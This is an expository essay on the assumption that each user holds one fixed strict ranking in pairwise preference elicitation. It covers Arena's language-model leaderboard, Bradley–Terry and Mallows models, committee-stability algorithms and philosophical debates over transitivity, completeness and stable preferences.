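# The consistency assumption in preference elicitation: fixed user rankings, hidden user types and preferences that depend on context

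## Rankings, pairwise questions and the consistency assumption

Preference elicitation means finding out what people want by asking them questions. People may be asked to rate an option out of ten or to rank all the options. In a pairwise comparison, which is simpler, they see two options and say which is better. Psychologists have worked with pairwise comparisons since the 1920s, and developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, now use them both to train models and to rank them. Each answer covers only one pair, so inferring what a person wants from the answers requires an assumption about how the person arrives at them. A common one, the consistency assumption, is that each person has a single ranking of all the options, from best to worst, and answers every question from it.

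### A vote on Arena

Arena is a large public example of pairwise elicitation. It began as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and was later called LMArena. According to Arena's *How It Works*, a user enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one, and the site then shows the models' names. The votes are used to rank the models on a public leaderboard. On 22 November, the text leaderboard was based on 9,241,799 votes on 427 models, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first, with a rating of 1,527 (Arena, 2026).

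Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, ask users to compare answers rather than score them because it is difficult to hold many different people to one grading standard. One user may give a seven to an answer that another gives a nine, but both can say which of two answers they prefer. However, each vote carries little information. The 427 models make 90,951 different pairs, and no user compares more than a small fraction of them. By January 2024 Chiang and colleagues had collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users, fewer than three votes each on average. Any conclusion about a single user's view of all the models therefore rests mostly on assumption.

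### Rankings of three options

A preference relation records how a person compares options, such as models. Each entry covers a pair of options and records whether the person prefers the first, prefers the second or finds them equally good. The relation is complete if it has an entry for every pair. A missing entry is different from a tie, because somebody who cannot say whether a blunt answer is better than a tactful one need not think they are equally good. The relation is strict if it has no ties. It is transitive if, for any three options a, b and c, a person who prefers a to b and b to c also prefers a to c.

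A relation with all of these properties is a strict ranking. Three options form three pairs, each with two possible answers, so there are eight patterns of answers. Six of them match the six ways to order three options. The other two are the cycle a over b, b over c and c over a, and its reverse. Transitivity excludes these two, a quarter of the patterns. With four options, 24 of the 64 possible patterns are rankings, and with five, only 120 of 1,024 are, so transitivity excludes nearly nine tenths of the patterns for five options.

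### The assumption and its authors' reservations

*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a leaderboard for language models on which sizeable minorities of users also find models they like near the top. In the paper, each user i has a strict ranking σᵢ of the language models. The paper makes the "key simplifying assumption that users are consistent", meaning that in a vote between models x and y, user i prefers x to y if and only if x comes before y in σᵢ.

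Because of the "if and only if", a user's ranking determines every vote in advance, and each vote reveals without error how the user orders that pair. That order never changes, so a single answer is enough to establish it.

The ranking orders models, but a user on Arena compares two texts, each a reply to one particular prompt. The consistency assumption therefore also requires somebody who ranks x above y to prefer x's reply both to a tax question and to a request for a sonnet, and to still prefer it if the same prompt is run again and both models reply differently. Other uses of pairwise data avoid this requirement. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, a survey of the statistics of pairwise comparison, that developers training a model on human feedback usually score a prompt and response together. When they rank models, they give each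 model a single score.

Haghtalab and colleagues acknowledge twice that this assumption is a simplification. In a footnote, they grant that a user's preferences may depend on the task or use case. They write that their model can accommodate this if the user is treated as a latent type, an unobserved label that includes all such factors, "so that preferences are fixed conditioned on the user's type." At the end of the paper, however, they list as a limitation that a user's type "deterministically yields their preference ranking over models," whereas real preferences may depend on the specific prompt and on the randomness of the models' responses. They add that the site often draws a new pair of models for each prompt within one conversation and counts each as a new vote, which can make a user's preferences vary. Arena's *FAQ* confirms that the site draws new models after every vote, even if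 the user stays in the same chat. Haghtalab and colleagues leave extending the framework to preferences that depend on the prompt for future work.

The two comments are not quite consistent. A user's label can account for the task if the user keeps the same task for every vote. But the prompt typically changes from one vote to the next, so a label meant to fix the user's answers would have to change with it.

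### Six claims in one

The assumption is short, but it bundles several claims about users:

- Completeness: the user has a preference to report on every pair of models.
- Strictness: that preference is never a tie.
- Transitivity: the user's preferences contain no cycles.
- Repetition: a user who gets the same question twice gives the same answer twice.
- Stability: the ranking behind the user's last vote is the ranking behind the first, however much time lies between them.
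- Independence from context: the prompt, the layout of the page and the earlier conversation make no difference to which of two models the user prefers.

Transitivity and stability over time can fail separately. A person may have a transitive ranking in the morning and a different transitive ranking at night. Someone else may give the same answers every time but always prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

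Arena's own design raises doubts about the first two. Besides the buttons for the two answers, it has offered "tie" and "both are bad" buttons, which Chiang and colleagues describe as meant for users who are unsure. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, examined 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions did not change in that period. On average, 17.1% of the votes were "both are bad." These votes do not necessarily violate strictness. In the simple model of a vote that Chen and colleagues propose, a voter presses this button when even the better answer falls short of what the voter will accept, so the voter may well still prefer one of the two. The vote does not record which, and a model in which every vote has a winner cannot represent it.

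The same votes also provide evidence about stability. For an unchanged pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and it also rose when Chen and colleagues followed the same voters over time. (A "voter" here is an identifier derived from a network address, so it may sometimes be a household or an office.) The stronger model's share of the votes that named a winner showed no trend in 2024. Voters as a group became harder to please but did not change which model they preferred. This supports the assumption, which concerns only the comparisons. The support is weaker than it may seem, though, because the share would also stay steady if as many users switched from x to y as from y to x.

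There is direct evidence against independence from context. In March 2026 Arena began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into votes between two models. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that these votes were biased towards the model on the left of the screen and towards models from the same organisation as the earlier turns of the conversation. A voter who would have chosen the other answer if the two had swapped sides was not applying a fixed ranking of models in that vote. Arena corrected for both biases when it computed the scores. It also left out the cases in which the user chose to skip, so every remaining vote of this kind has a winner. Completeness and strictness hold in those data because of this exclusion.

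### How rankings vary from user to user

About differences between people the assumption is entirely permissive. Two users may rank the models in opposite orders, and each is still consistent. What a method built on it needs is a description of how rankings are spread over the population, and a standard one is the Mallows model, which the statistician Colin Mallows published in 1957. It starts from a central ranking π and a number φ between 0 and 1. The probability of any ranking r is proportional to

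φ^d(r, π),

where d(r, π) is the number of pairs that r and π order differently. With φ near 0 almost everybody holds the central ranking, and with φ equal to 1 all rankings are equally common.

Suppose the central ranking is a, b, c and φ is 0.5. Each disagreement with the centre then halves a ranking's weight. The weights add up to 2.625, and dividing each weight by that total gives the ranking's probability.

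| Ranking | Pairs ordered differently | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0 | 1 | 38.1% |
| b, a, c | 1 | 0.5 | 19.0% |
| a, c, b | 1 | 0.5 | 19.0% |
| b, c, a | 2 | 0.25 | 9.5% |
| c, a, b | 2 | 0.25 | 9.5% |
| c, b, a | 3 | 0.125 | 4.8% |

The users whose rankings place a before b together make up two thirds of this population. Haghtalab and colleagues test their leaderboard on artificial users drawn from mixtures of such models, which have several central rankings instead of one.

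In this model, only the user's ranking is random, and it determines all of the user's answers. This can't be checked if each user votes only once, because two thirds of the votes would go to a over b whether users kept one ranking for life or drew a new one before every question.

### One Bradley–Terry model for everybody

Arena itself makes nearly the opposite assumption. It fits a Bradley–Terry model, which goes back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and takes its name from a paper that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each option x has one score uₓ, and the probability that x beats y in a comparison is

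P(x beats y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(uₓ − u_y)).

The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, as Fang and colleagues stress, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change them. If a, b and c have scores of 2, 1 and 0, then a beats b with probability 73%, b beats c with probability 73%, and a beats c with probability 88%. Arena's published ratings are scores of this kind on a larger scale.

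The formula has no term for the user, so a beats b 73% of the time whoever is voting, and the remaining 27% is noise. Haghtalab and colleagues consider this the main conceptual flaw of the leaderboard, because it treats all votes as coming from one generic person. In their example, 60% of users rank six models, a to f, in alphabetical order and 40% rank them in reverse. Every user is perfectly consistent, but the alphabetically earlier model in each pair wins only 60% of the votes.

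No set of Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce the 60% win rate in every pair. A 60% chance of a beating b requires a score difference of about 0.41, and so does a 60% chance of b beating c. The difference between a and c is then about 0.81, so a would beat c 69% of the time, not 60%. The best-fitting scores still rank the models in order from a to f, so the top three are the three that 40% of users like least. Haghtalab and colleagues also construct a second population, split equally among ten different rankings, with the same 60% in every pair. Both populations therefore produce the same Bradley–Terry leaderboard, although every user's favourite in the second is a, b or c.

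The Bradley–Terry model allows people to answer erratically. If three items have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and each answer is independent of the others, about one in eight sets of three pairwise answers forms a cycle. Under the consistency assumption, cycles never occur, so a single cycle is enough to refute the assumption for that user. When votes disagree, the Bradley–Terry model treats the disagreement as noise around a shared scale, while the consistency assumption attributes it to differences between people who never err.

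A model can allow for both differences between users and noise. Fang and colleagues describe mixtures of Bradley–Terry models, in which each hidden group of users has its own scores and every vote is still subject to chance. These mixtures are "notoriously difficult to analyze," according to the survey, and this difficulty is probably one reason researchers assume there is no noise.

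## What a fixed ranking makes possible in elicitation

The consistency assumption lets an elicitation method infer answers to questions it has not asked and treat several answers from one user as evidence about a single ranking. Both save many questions, but they depend on users actually answering from one ranking. The method usually cannot detect when a user does not.

### Sorting with few questions

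Suppose a user has ranked 15 options and a new one arrives, which could go in any of 16 places. The user first compares it with the eighth option. If the user prefers the new option, transitivity puts it above the ninth to the fifteenth as well, and eight places remain. Three more questions cut these to four, then two, then one, so four answers settle all fifteen comparisons.

Ranking 20 options by inserting them one at a time takes at most 69 questions, although the options form 190 pairs. No method can guarantee a full ranking in fewer than 62. Twenty options have 20! possible rankings, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, and for any question, one of the two answers leaves at least half of the remaining rankings possible. Since log₂(20!) is about 61.1, 61 answers are not always enough. A sorting procedure from 1959 never needs more than 62.

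These savings depend on every part of the assumption. The user must have an answer to each question, and it can't be a tie. The method uses transitivity to fill in the pairs that the user never sees. It never asks about a pair twice, so it relies on the first answer still being true when the user gives the last one, and on earlier questions not influencing later answers.

Even so, sorting all 427 models on Arena's leaderboard would take at least 3,121 answers from each user, so a practical method has to learn less than the full ranking. *Efficient Ensemble Selection from Binary and Pairwise Feedback* (2026) describes a way to check a shortlist with few comparisons. With 20 models and a shortlist of five, the user first finds a favourite among the five in four comparisons, starting with two models and comparing each winner with the next model. The user then compares the favourite with each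 of the 15 models outside the shortlist. By transitivity, a model that beats the favourite also beats the other four, so 19 answers identify every outside model that this user prefers to the whole shortlist. By the paper's formula, 1,280 randomly chosen users are enough to estimate each outside model's support to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence.

### Questions guided by earlier rankings

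Some rankings are more likely than others, and a method that uses these probabilities can ask fewer questions. Peters and Procaccia (2021), in *Preference Elicitation as Average-Case Sorting*, use the insertion method but choose each question by probability. If a new option almost certainly belongs near the top, the user first compares it with an option near the top rather than the middle one. They try to make each question halve the probability rather than the number of possible places.

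The average number of questions then depends on the entropy of the population's rankings, a measure of how unpredictable they are. No scheme of yes-or-no questions can need fewer questions on average than the entropy in bits. With m options and entropy H, the method needs at most H + 2(m − 1) questions on average. For 20 options, H is 61.1 bits if all rankings are equally likely and about 35.5 bits in a Mallows model with φ = 0.5. A mixture of k Mallows models adds at most log₂ k bits to the entropy of its most unpredictable component, so not knowing which of eight groups a user belongs to raises the minimum by at most three questions, provided the user stays in the same group.

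The gains were smaller on real rankings. Peters and Procaccia took 69 collections of complete rankings and put the voters in random order. Before questioning each voter, they fitted a Mallows model to the rankings collected so far. This saved 10.1% of the questions on average. The average per voter fell from 23.4 questions to 21.0 for 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, and from 10.5 to 7.5 for six candidates in Burlington's 2009 mayoral election. Voters with unusual rankings had to answer more questions than others. The voters could not contradict themselves, because a program read their answers off rankings they had already submitted, and Peters and Procaccia had removed every vote with a tie.

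They also worry that, in live use, a user may notice from the questions which ranking the system expects and go along with it to save effort. The answers would then depend on how the system asks, and the fitted model would look better than it is.

### Two populations with the same percentages

The other job of the assumption, linking answers from one user, matters most where users disagree. Of the two six-model populations that Haghtalab and colleagues constructed, one is polarised between the alphabetical ranking (60% of users) and its reverse (40%). In the other, mixed population, a tenth of the users hold each of these rankings:

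abcfde, cbdfea, cdafbe, aebfdc, bedfac, adefcb, adefbc, bcefad, bcefda, acdfeb.

In each of the 15 pairs, the alphabetically earlier model is above the other in six of the ten rankings, so no number of separate votes can distinguish the two populations. But a leaderboard headed by a, b and c serves only the mixed population well.

Two answers from the same user are enough to tell these populations apart. Suppose each user compares a with b and then b with c.

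| One user's two answers | Polarised | Mixed | Either, if users draw a new ranking for each question |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b, b over c | 60% | 30% | 36% |
| a over b, c over b | 0% | 30% | 24% |
| b over a, b over c | 0% | 30% | 24% |
| b over a, c over b | 40% | 10% | 16% |

The last column shows what the assumption contributes. If users picked a fresh ranking from the population before every question, their two answers would be independent, and the populations would again look identical. There would also be no lasting group of 40% for a leaderboard to fail, only a 40% chance that any given user dislikes the top three at any given moment. Linked answers are informative because something about the user persists from one to the next. (Two answers don't always suffice, since other populations differ only in longer sets of answers.)

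### Local stability

To judge whether a leaderboard serves minorities, Haghtalab and colleagues treat its top k models as a committee and apply local stability, a standard from election theory. A committee is locally stable unless more than 1/k of users prefer the same outside model to every member. The threshold is 1/k because that is each member's equal share of the users. The committee's stability ratio is s × k, where s is the largest share of users who prefer any one outside model to every member. A ratio above 1 violates local stability.

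In the polarised population, 40% of users prefer f to every member of the committee {a, b, c}. That share is 1.2 times one third, so the ratio is 1.2. It rises to 1.6 with {a, b, c, d} and to 2 with the first five models. Replacing c with f in the committee of three lowers the ratio to zero, because the committee then includes the first choice of the alphabetical voters, a, and that of the other voters, f. In the mixed population, {a, b, c} already has a ratio of zero.

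Not every population has a locally stable committee. *MILP the Gap* (Zilberstein, Martins and Berker, 2026) explains that for some populations, whichever k models one chooses, nearly 2/(k + 1) of the users prefer some outsider to all of them. For a committee of five, that is nearly a third of the users, while local stability allows only a fifth. A formula in *A Few Good Choices* (Song, Nguyen and Lin, 2025) implies that every population has a committee of five that limits each outsider's support to at most 46.5% of the users. Methods therefore aim for approximate stability, which allows an outsider the support of γ/k of the users for some constant γ.

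### The committee algorithm

Haghtalab and colleagues adapt an algorithm from *Approximately Stable Committee Selection* (Jiang, Munagala and Wang, 2019), which assumes that every voter's full ranking is available. Their version uses only pairwise answers from a sample of users. Its basic step is to find which of two sets of models a user prefers, meaning the set that contains the model the user ranks highest. The user finds a favourite in each set by knockout and then compares the two favourites, which takes 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 comparisons for two sets of five.

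Leaving sampling error aside, the algorithm works as follows:

1. It divides the k places among sub-committees of shrinking size, about k/2, k/4, k/8 and so on. For 32 places the sizes are 16, 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1.
2. It computes a stable lottery, which is a probability distribution over sub-committees of the current size, kₜ. For any outsider, the share of users who prefer it to a randomly drawn sub-committee is at most about 1/kₜ on average. With rankings such a lottery always exists, even where no stable committee does.
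3. It asks sampled users to compare sub-committees from the lottery. A user counts as satisfied with a sub-committee that is at least as good, for that user, as a quarter or more of the lottery's draws. The algorithm adds the sub-committee that leaves the fewest users unsatisfied.
4. It sets the satisfied users aside. In practice it samples new users, asks them about the sub-committees chosen so far and keeps those whom none of them satisfies.
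5. It returns to the second step with the remaining users and the next, smaller size.

The guarantee follows from transitivity. If a user is satisfied with sub-committee S but prefers some outsider x to everything in S, then the user also prefers x to every draw that S matches or beats, which is at least a quarter of the lottery. On average, at most 1/kₜ of the users prefer x to a draw, so at most 4/kₜ of them can be satisfied with S and still prefer x. In the first round kₜ is k/2, so this bound is 8/k. Some sub-committee in the lottery always leaves at most a quarter of the users unsatisfied, so the next round has at most a quarter of the users and half as many places, which gives 4/k. The bounds for all rounds, 8/k + 4/k + 2/k and so on, add up to at most 16/k.

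Sampling error weakens the guarantee to 16 + O(ε), where ε is the error the method tolerates in its estimates. Haghtalab and colleagues calculate a factor of 18.97 for ε = 0.01 and 39.2 for ε = 0.05. The method needs on the order of (k/ε²) log(m/(εδ)) comparisons per user, where δ is the accepted chance of failure. For a fixed ε, this is about k, up to logarithmic factors, so the number of models on the leaderboard has little effect on it.

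The guarantee excludes nothing unless the committee size k is greater than 16. It caps the share of users who support an outsider at 16/k, which is 320% when k = 5. The number of comparisons also includes a large constant. With ε = 0.05, each estimate about a user requires at least 400 sampled sub-committees, whereas 69 questions would be enough to sort 20 models completely, so the theoretical saving comes with long leaderboards.

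Methods that start from complete rankings achieve better factors. According to Song and colleagues, later researchers lowered the 16 to 9.82 and then to 5.03, and Zilberstein and colleagues put the current figure at about 4.91. Turning committees into a whole leaderboard also weakens the guarantee, because every top k has to be approximately stable at once. Haghtalab and colleagues propose two ranking methods. One computes committees of sizes 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on and lists them one after another, which multiplies the factor by four. The other adds one model at a time and has no strong guarantee, though it did slightly better in their simulations.

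### What the simulations found

The algorithm chooses each question based on earlier answers, so Haghtalab and colleagues could not run it on votes that Arena had already collected and simulated users instead. In one set of experiments, they drew k central rankings of 20 models at random, built a mixture of k Mallows distributions around them and selected a committee of k models. The algorithm's committees were stable at every size they tried, which is far better than the 16/k bound. The top k of a Bradley–Terry ranking violated stability at many sizes when φ was 0.1 or 0.5. A committee of the top models from each central ranking did well when φ was small, but it was unstable when φ was 0.9 because many users' favourites then differed from their group's.

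Another simulation used Arena data from 2025. Haghtalab and colleagues took the 20 models with the highest Bradley–Terry scores and the 20 largest prompt categories, and fitted a separate Bradley–Terry ranking in each category. They used these as the central rankings of a mixture, weighting each by the number of votes in its category.

| φ | Top-k sets of the Bradley–Terry ranking that broke stability | Top-k sets of the two new rankings that did |
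|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | k = 4 and k = 5 | none |
| 0.5 | k = 5 | none |
| 0.9 | none | none |

The central rankings explain most of this pattern. An early preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in two categories that together carried 30% of the weight, but sixth in the overall Bradley–Terry ranking. With φ at 0.1, about nine tenths of the users in those categories still rank the preview first, or 27% of all users. That is less than a third but more than a quarter, so the top three pass and the top four and five fail. The top six include the preview.

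The harm to these users was probably small. In one of the two categories, the runner-up was the released version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which led the Bradley–Terry ranking, and in the other it was a version of GPT-4o, which came second. Most users whom the leaderboard failed by the standard of local stability would therefore have found their second choice among its top two models. A strict ranking records which model a user prefers but not by how much, so local stability does not distinguish a near-tie from a strong dislike.

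More importantly, neither set of simulations could test the consistency assumption. Each simulated user received one ranking from a mixture and answered every question from it, so no user gave conflicting answers. The Arena-based simulation also treated categories of prompt as types of user. Someone who asks for code and later for a poem belongs to two categories in the data, but each simulated user had one fixed ranking. The results show that the method can protect minorities if users are consistent, but they provide no evidence about what happens if users are inconsistent.

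The simulated users also answered more comparisons than real users do. In a sample run for a committee of five, the algorithm drew 18,540 users. The median user made 38 comparisons and the busiest made 98, more than it takes to sort all 20 models. In the Arena-based runs, the median was 24 comparisons for the ranking method with checkpoints and 5 for the method that adds one model at a time, which needed 74,150 users. Arena's early voters averaged fewer than three votes each. To use these methods, a site would need people to keep voting for longer and their rankings to stay fixed for longer.

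### Wrong answers and cycles

In the earlier example, a user inserts a new option into a ranking of 15 by answering four questions. If each answer has a one in ten chance of being wrong, independently of the others, all four are right with probability 0.9⁴, or 66%. Otherwise the option usually ends up in the wrong place, and an early mistake can move it a long way. For example, if the option belongs at the very top but the user mistakenly places it below the eighth option, the method then searches only the lower half. Even with three correct answers after that, the option lands in ninth place.

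The method can't detect the mistake from the answers. Four answers have 16 possible patterns, and each corresponds to exactly one of the 16 places, so the method always finishes with a valid ranking. A method that asks only questions whose answers it can't predict has no spare answers to check the others against. The problem grows with the number of options. With the same error rate over 62 questions, the user gets everything right about once in 700 attempts. If the error rate is one in a hundred, the chance of getting all 62 right is 54%.

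Repeating questions helps if the errors are random, but not if the user reliably gives answers that fit no ranking. With random errors, asking each question three times and taking the majority answer reduces the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. The insertion is then correct 89% of the time, but it takes up to twelve questions instead of four.

A user might always prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. A knockout method for finding this user's favourite could start by comparing a and b. Option a wins, then loses to c, so the method reports c. If the method starts with b and c, b wins, then loses to a, so it reports a. The last option to enter always wins, because each option beats only one of the others and the first winner has already beaten that one. The user answers honestly and would give the same answers tomorrow, but the result depends only on the order of the questions.

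This kind of error also affects the measurement of stability. Suppose the committee is {a, b} and the outsider is c. The knockout identifies a as the user's favourite member, c then beats a, and the method counts this user among those who prefer c to the whole committee, but the user prefers b to c. One extra question, comparing c with b, would have revealed the cycle. In a set of five, confirming that the winner beats all the other members can take seven comparisons instead of four. If the winner loses one of the extra comparisons, the set may have no favourite.

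## Why one strict ranking per person is a simplification

The methods described so far fail for a user who prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, but such a user might exist and might not be making a mistake. Experiments can test whether people actually have strict rankings, but whether a rational person must have one is a philosophical question. A ranking could also be a useful model even if reason does not require it and nobody fits it exactly. Of the claims that make up the consistency assumption, transitivity has strong philosophical support and completeness has rather less, while whether preferences are stable is a purely factual question.

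### Transitivity and the money pump

In *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (1955), Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes describe a Mr. S., whose department head offers him three jobs: a full professorship at $5,000 (a), an associate professorship at $5,500 (b) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (c). He prefers a to b and b to c because the higher rank outweighs a small difference in pay. But he prefers c to a because the $1,000 difference outweighs rank. Each preference is sensible on its own, but no strict ranking fits all three. A language model user could form the same pattern by ignoring small differences in speed but not large ones.

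Davidson and colleagues object that Mr. S. can't choose rationally among the three jobs, because whichever he picks, he prefers another. They add a story they credit to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation. The department head charges Mr. S. $25 to swap c for b, then another $25 to swap b for a, and then points out that Mr. S. prefers c to a. Philosophers call a person in this position a money pump.

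The obvious objection is that Mr. S. should foresee the loss. Suppose he holds a and knows that he will get three offers: c for a, then b for c, then a⁻ for b, where a⁻ is job a minus a small payment. If he considers each offer by itself, he accepts all three and ends up back in his original job, minus the payment. If he looks ahead, he realises that he would accept the last offer, so accepting the second would leave him with a⁻. He prefers c to a⁻, so he accepts the first offer, refuses the second and pays nothing.

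In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) accepts this objection and changes the order of the offers. The department head now asks for the payment first. Mr. S. holds *a* until he accepts an offer, which ends the series. He decides what to do by reasoning backward from the last offer.

| Offer | If he accepts | If he refuses | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third: swap a for c | c | a | Accepts, because he prefers c to a |
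| Second: swap a for b | b | c, through the third offer | Accepts, because he prefers b to c |
| First: pay to keep a | a⁻ | b, through the second offer | Accepts, because he prefers a⁻ to b |

Mr. S. pays at once, although he could have kept a for nothing by refusing all three offers. Foresight no longer protects him, since it is his foresight that makes him pay. Besides the cycle itself, the argument needs six premises:

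1. Anyone who strictly prefers one option to another would give up some small amount to have it. This is why Mr. S. prefers a⁻, and not only a, to b.
2. A rational person predicts their own later choices and takes them into account, at least as long as they have not yet chosen irrationally.
3. Only the options still within reach matter to a choice.
4. It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
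5. Somebody could actually make this series of offers.
6. If certain preferences would force a person to act irrationally in some possible situation, they are irrational in every situation.

The third premise is the easiest to dispute. Mr. S. could decide at the start to refuse every offer and stick to that plan. When the third offer came, he would have to turn down c, which he prefers to a, because of his earlier decision. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational, but people who value keeping to a plan may disagree.

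Mr. S. could also redescribe the options by saying that paying for a is worse when he could have kept it for free, so in this situation he prefers b to a⁻ after all. Gustafsson replies that if people may divide outcomes as finely as they like, any sequence of choices is rational, because a finer description always removes the contradiction. He therefore counts two outcomes as different only if a rational person may care about the difference.

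If the argument works, it rules out cycles in what a rational person prefers at one time. It assumes that Mr. S.'s preferences stay the same during the trades, so it doesn't count against changing one's mind. Gustafsson makes clear that it also doesn't predict that people with cyclic preferences will lose money. Whether real people have such preferences has to be tested in the laboratory, where it is hard to tell a cyclic preference from a mistaken choice.

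### Completeness and small improvements

A strict ranking also places every option above or below every other. Davidson and colleagues anticipated the objection that some things can't be compared, and gave the example of asking whether the Venus de Milo is better than *Don Giovanni*. They answered that the requirement applies only within a chosen set of options, so one can leave out whatever can't be compared with the rest. This works for a theorist who chooses the set, but is less helpful for a public leaderboard, which has to include a model that writes good code along with one that writes good verse.

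The main argument against completeness rests on small improvements. *The Possibility of Parity* (Chang 2002) traces it to Ronald de Sousa and later work by Joseph Raz and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong. Suppose neither a career as a lawyer nor a career as a philosopher is better than the other. If the lawyer's salary rises by $1,000, the legal career is better than it was, but it still doesn't seem better than the philosophical one. If the two careers had been equally good, any improvement to one would have made it better than the other, so they weren't equal. Raz called such options incommensurable, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*. Chang thinks that they may still be comparable, and that a fourth relation, which she calls being on a par, can hold between them.

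One reply is that we don't know which career is better. Chang first answers with an example about taste. Someone drinks a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea and judges that neither tastes better. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea, but not better than the coffee. It is hard to see what this person could be ignorant of, since the question is only which drink tastes better to them. When Jeff McMahan suggested that the memory of the coffee might fade before the tea arrived, Chang replaced the drinks with two dresses hanging side by side. A voter on Arena is in much the same position, comparing two answers on the screen using only their own judgement.

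Chang defends the argument for careers as well. She assumes that one extra dollar of salary can't turn a worse career into a better one. If someone raises a career's salary a dollar at a time until the career goes from worse than another to better, at some point it must be neither better nor worse. But the two can't be equally good at that point, because then fifty cents less would make the first career worse and fifty cents more would make it better, so a single dollar would turn a worse career into a better one.

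Another reply appeals to vagueness. In *The case for comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022) consider the claim that neither George Carlin nor Richard Pryor was the funnier comedian, and that they were not equally funny either. They compare it to saying that a man with thinning hair is not bald but not *not* bald. They suggest the speaker means that he is not definitely either. In the same way, one comedian may be funnier, or the two may be equally funny, even though it isn't definite which. They also argue that someone who likes broccoli and doesn't like chocolate can conclude that they like broccoli more than chocolate. This inference seems valid whatever the two things are, which is hard to explain if some things people like are incomparable with some things they don't.

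Chang argued that hard comparisons feel different from cases of vagueness. We can decide a borderline case of baldness either way, but in a hard comparison we have positive grounds for denying that either option is better. Dorr and colleagues answer that this relies on a disputed picture of what vagueness is like. Their case seems strongest for words such as "better" and "funnier", which are certainly vague.

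All three views raise the same problem for elicitation. The consistency assumption requires the user to answer from the ranking, but in a hard case the user can't do so on any of these views. If the user has no ranking of the two options, there is none to report. If it is vague which ranking the user has, several answers are equally defensible. If there is a fact about the ranking that the user doesn't know, the answer is a guess.

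Gustafsson also offers a money-pump argument for completeness. Somebody who can't rank coffee and tea might swap a coffee for a tea, and then the tea for a slightly worse cup of the same coffee. Neither swap goes against their preferences, but they end up with less than they had. Gustafsson agrees that this version fails, since nothing forces them to make either swap. His repaired version is longer and needs ten premises instead of six. It also relies on the premise that only options that are still available matter. A person who refuses the worse coffee because they remember giving up the better one avoids this loss without a complete ranking. The case that rational preferences must be complete is therefore weaker than the case against cycles.

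### Strictness and the 401 cups of coffee

A strict ranking has no ties, but nobody thinks it is irrational to be indifferent between two options. The usual economic model allows ties but requires indifference to be transitive: if a person is indifferent between a and b and between b and c, they must be indifferent between a and c. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, disputed this requirement. His example, quoted in Suzuki (2010), *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, is a person who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. Someone prepares 401 cups, with sugar increasing from one cube to five in steps of a hundredth of a cube. The person can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so they are indifferent between them, but they prefer the first cup to the last.

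Luce's alternative, the semiorder, allows for a threshold of discrimination. As Suzuki explains, Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes later proved that for a finite set of options, a semiorder is exactly a pattern of preferences that fits the rule

x is preferred to y if and only if u(x) > u(y) + δ,

where u gives each option a score and δ is the smallest difference that the person notices. Strict preference remains transitive under this rule, because two noticeable differences in the same direction add up to a larger one. Only indifference fails to be transitive. Jamison and Lau (1973), in *Semiorders and the Theory of Choice*, point out that the usual model implies almost perfect powers of discrimination. It amounts to setting δ to zero.

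Davidson and colleagues answered this kind of example a year before Luce's paper appeared. Someone who regards neighbouring cups as equal would exchange each for the next and, after 400 fair swaps, end up with the coffee containing five cubes. To be rational, they argue, this person must believe that some neighbouring cups differ in value, even without being able to tell which. Gustafsson adds that the differences can show up indirectly. If three lumps taste different from one but not from two, then one and two differ in how they compare with three.

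These replies may show that a rational person has a finer ranking than their palate can detect. But they don't help a method that relies on people choosing between two neighbouring cups. If the form has no option for a tie, the answer doesn't record a preference between the two tastes.

A user who can't tell two options apart might choose between them at random. Suppose options a, b and c have scores of 0, 0.6 and 1.2, and the user can't detect a difference smaller than 1. The user always chooses c over a but guesses on the other two pairs. A quarter of the time, the three answers form a cycle (a over b, b over c, c over a), although the user's preferences contain none. Repeating the questions would expose the guesses, because the answers for those two pairs would vary.

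The choice might also come from a secondary consideration, and then asking again doesn't help. Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker with a sweet tooth who takes less sugar whenever the difference is too small to taste. This person chooses one lump over two and two over three, but three over one, and would choose the same way every time. A voter who picks the shorter of two answers whenever they seem equally good could produce the same cycle if the better answers also tend to be longer.

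### Stability and constructed preferences

People can rationally change their preferences over time, for instance because they learn something or get bored. Davidson and colleagues considered someone who ranks x above y and y above z at one time, and z above x later. They suggested treating x at the two times as two different options, which removes the conflict. But then we can no longer use an answer about the earlier x to infer anything about the later one.

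They also noticed a deeper difficulty, which is that Mr. S. can't make his three choices at the same instant. Each might come from a different momentary ranking, and each of those rankings might be transitive. If a preference is only a single choice, no one can establish a person's ranking of more than two options. They concluded that a preference is better understood as a disposition that lasts for some time, with choices as evidence of it. Testing transitivity therefore requires preferences to be somewhat stable.

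Many psychologists doubt that such dispositions exist. Paul Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often work out a preference when somebody asks for it, instead of recalling one they already have. Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic collected the research behind this view in a 2006 book with the same title. In their account, people are most likely to construct a preference when the options are unfamiliar, when each option is better in some respect, or when they have to turn a feeling into a number. Much of the evidence comes from questions whose wording or format changes the answer. When someone votes between two new answers to a new prompt, the options are unfamiliar, and often each is better in some respect.

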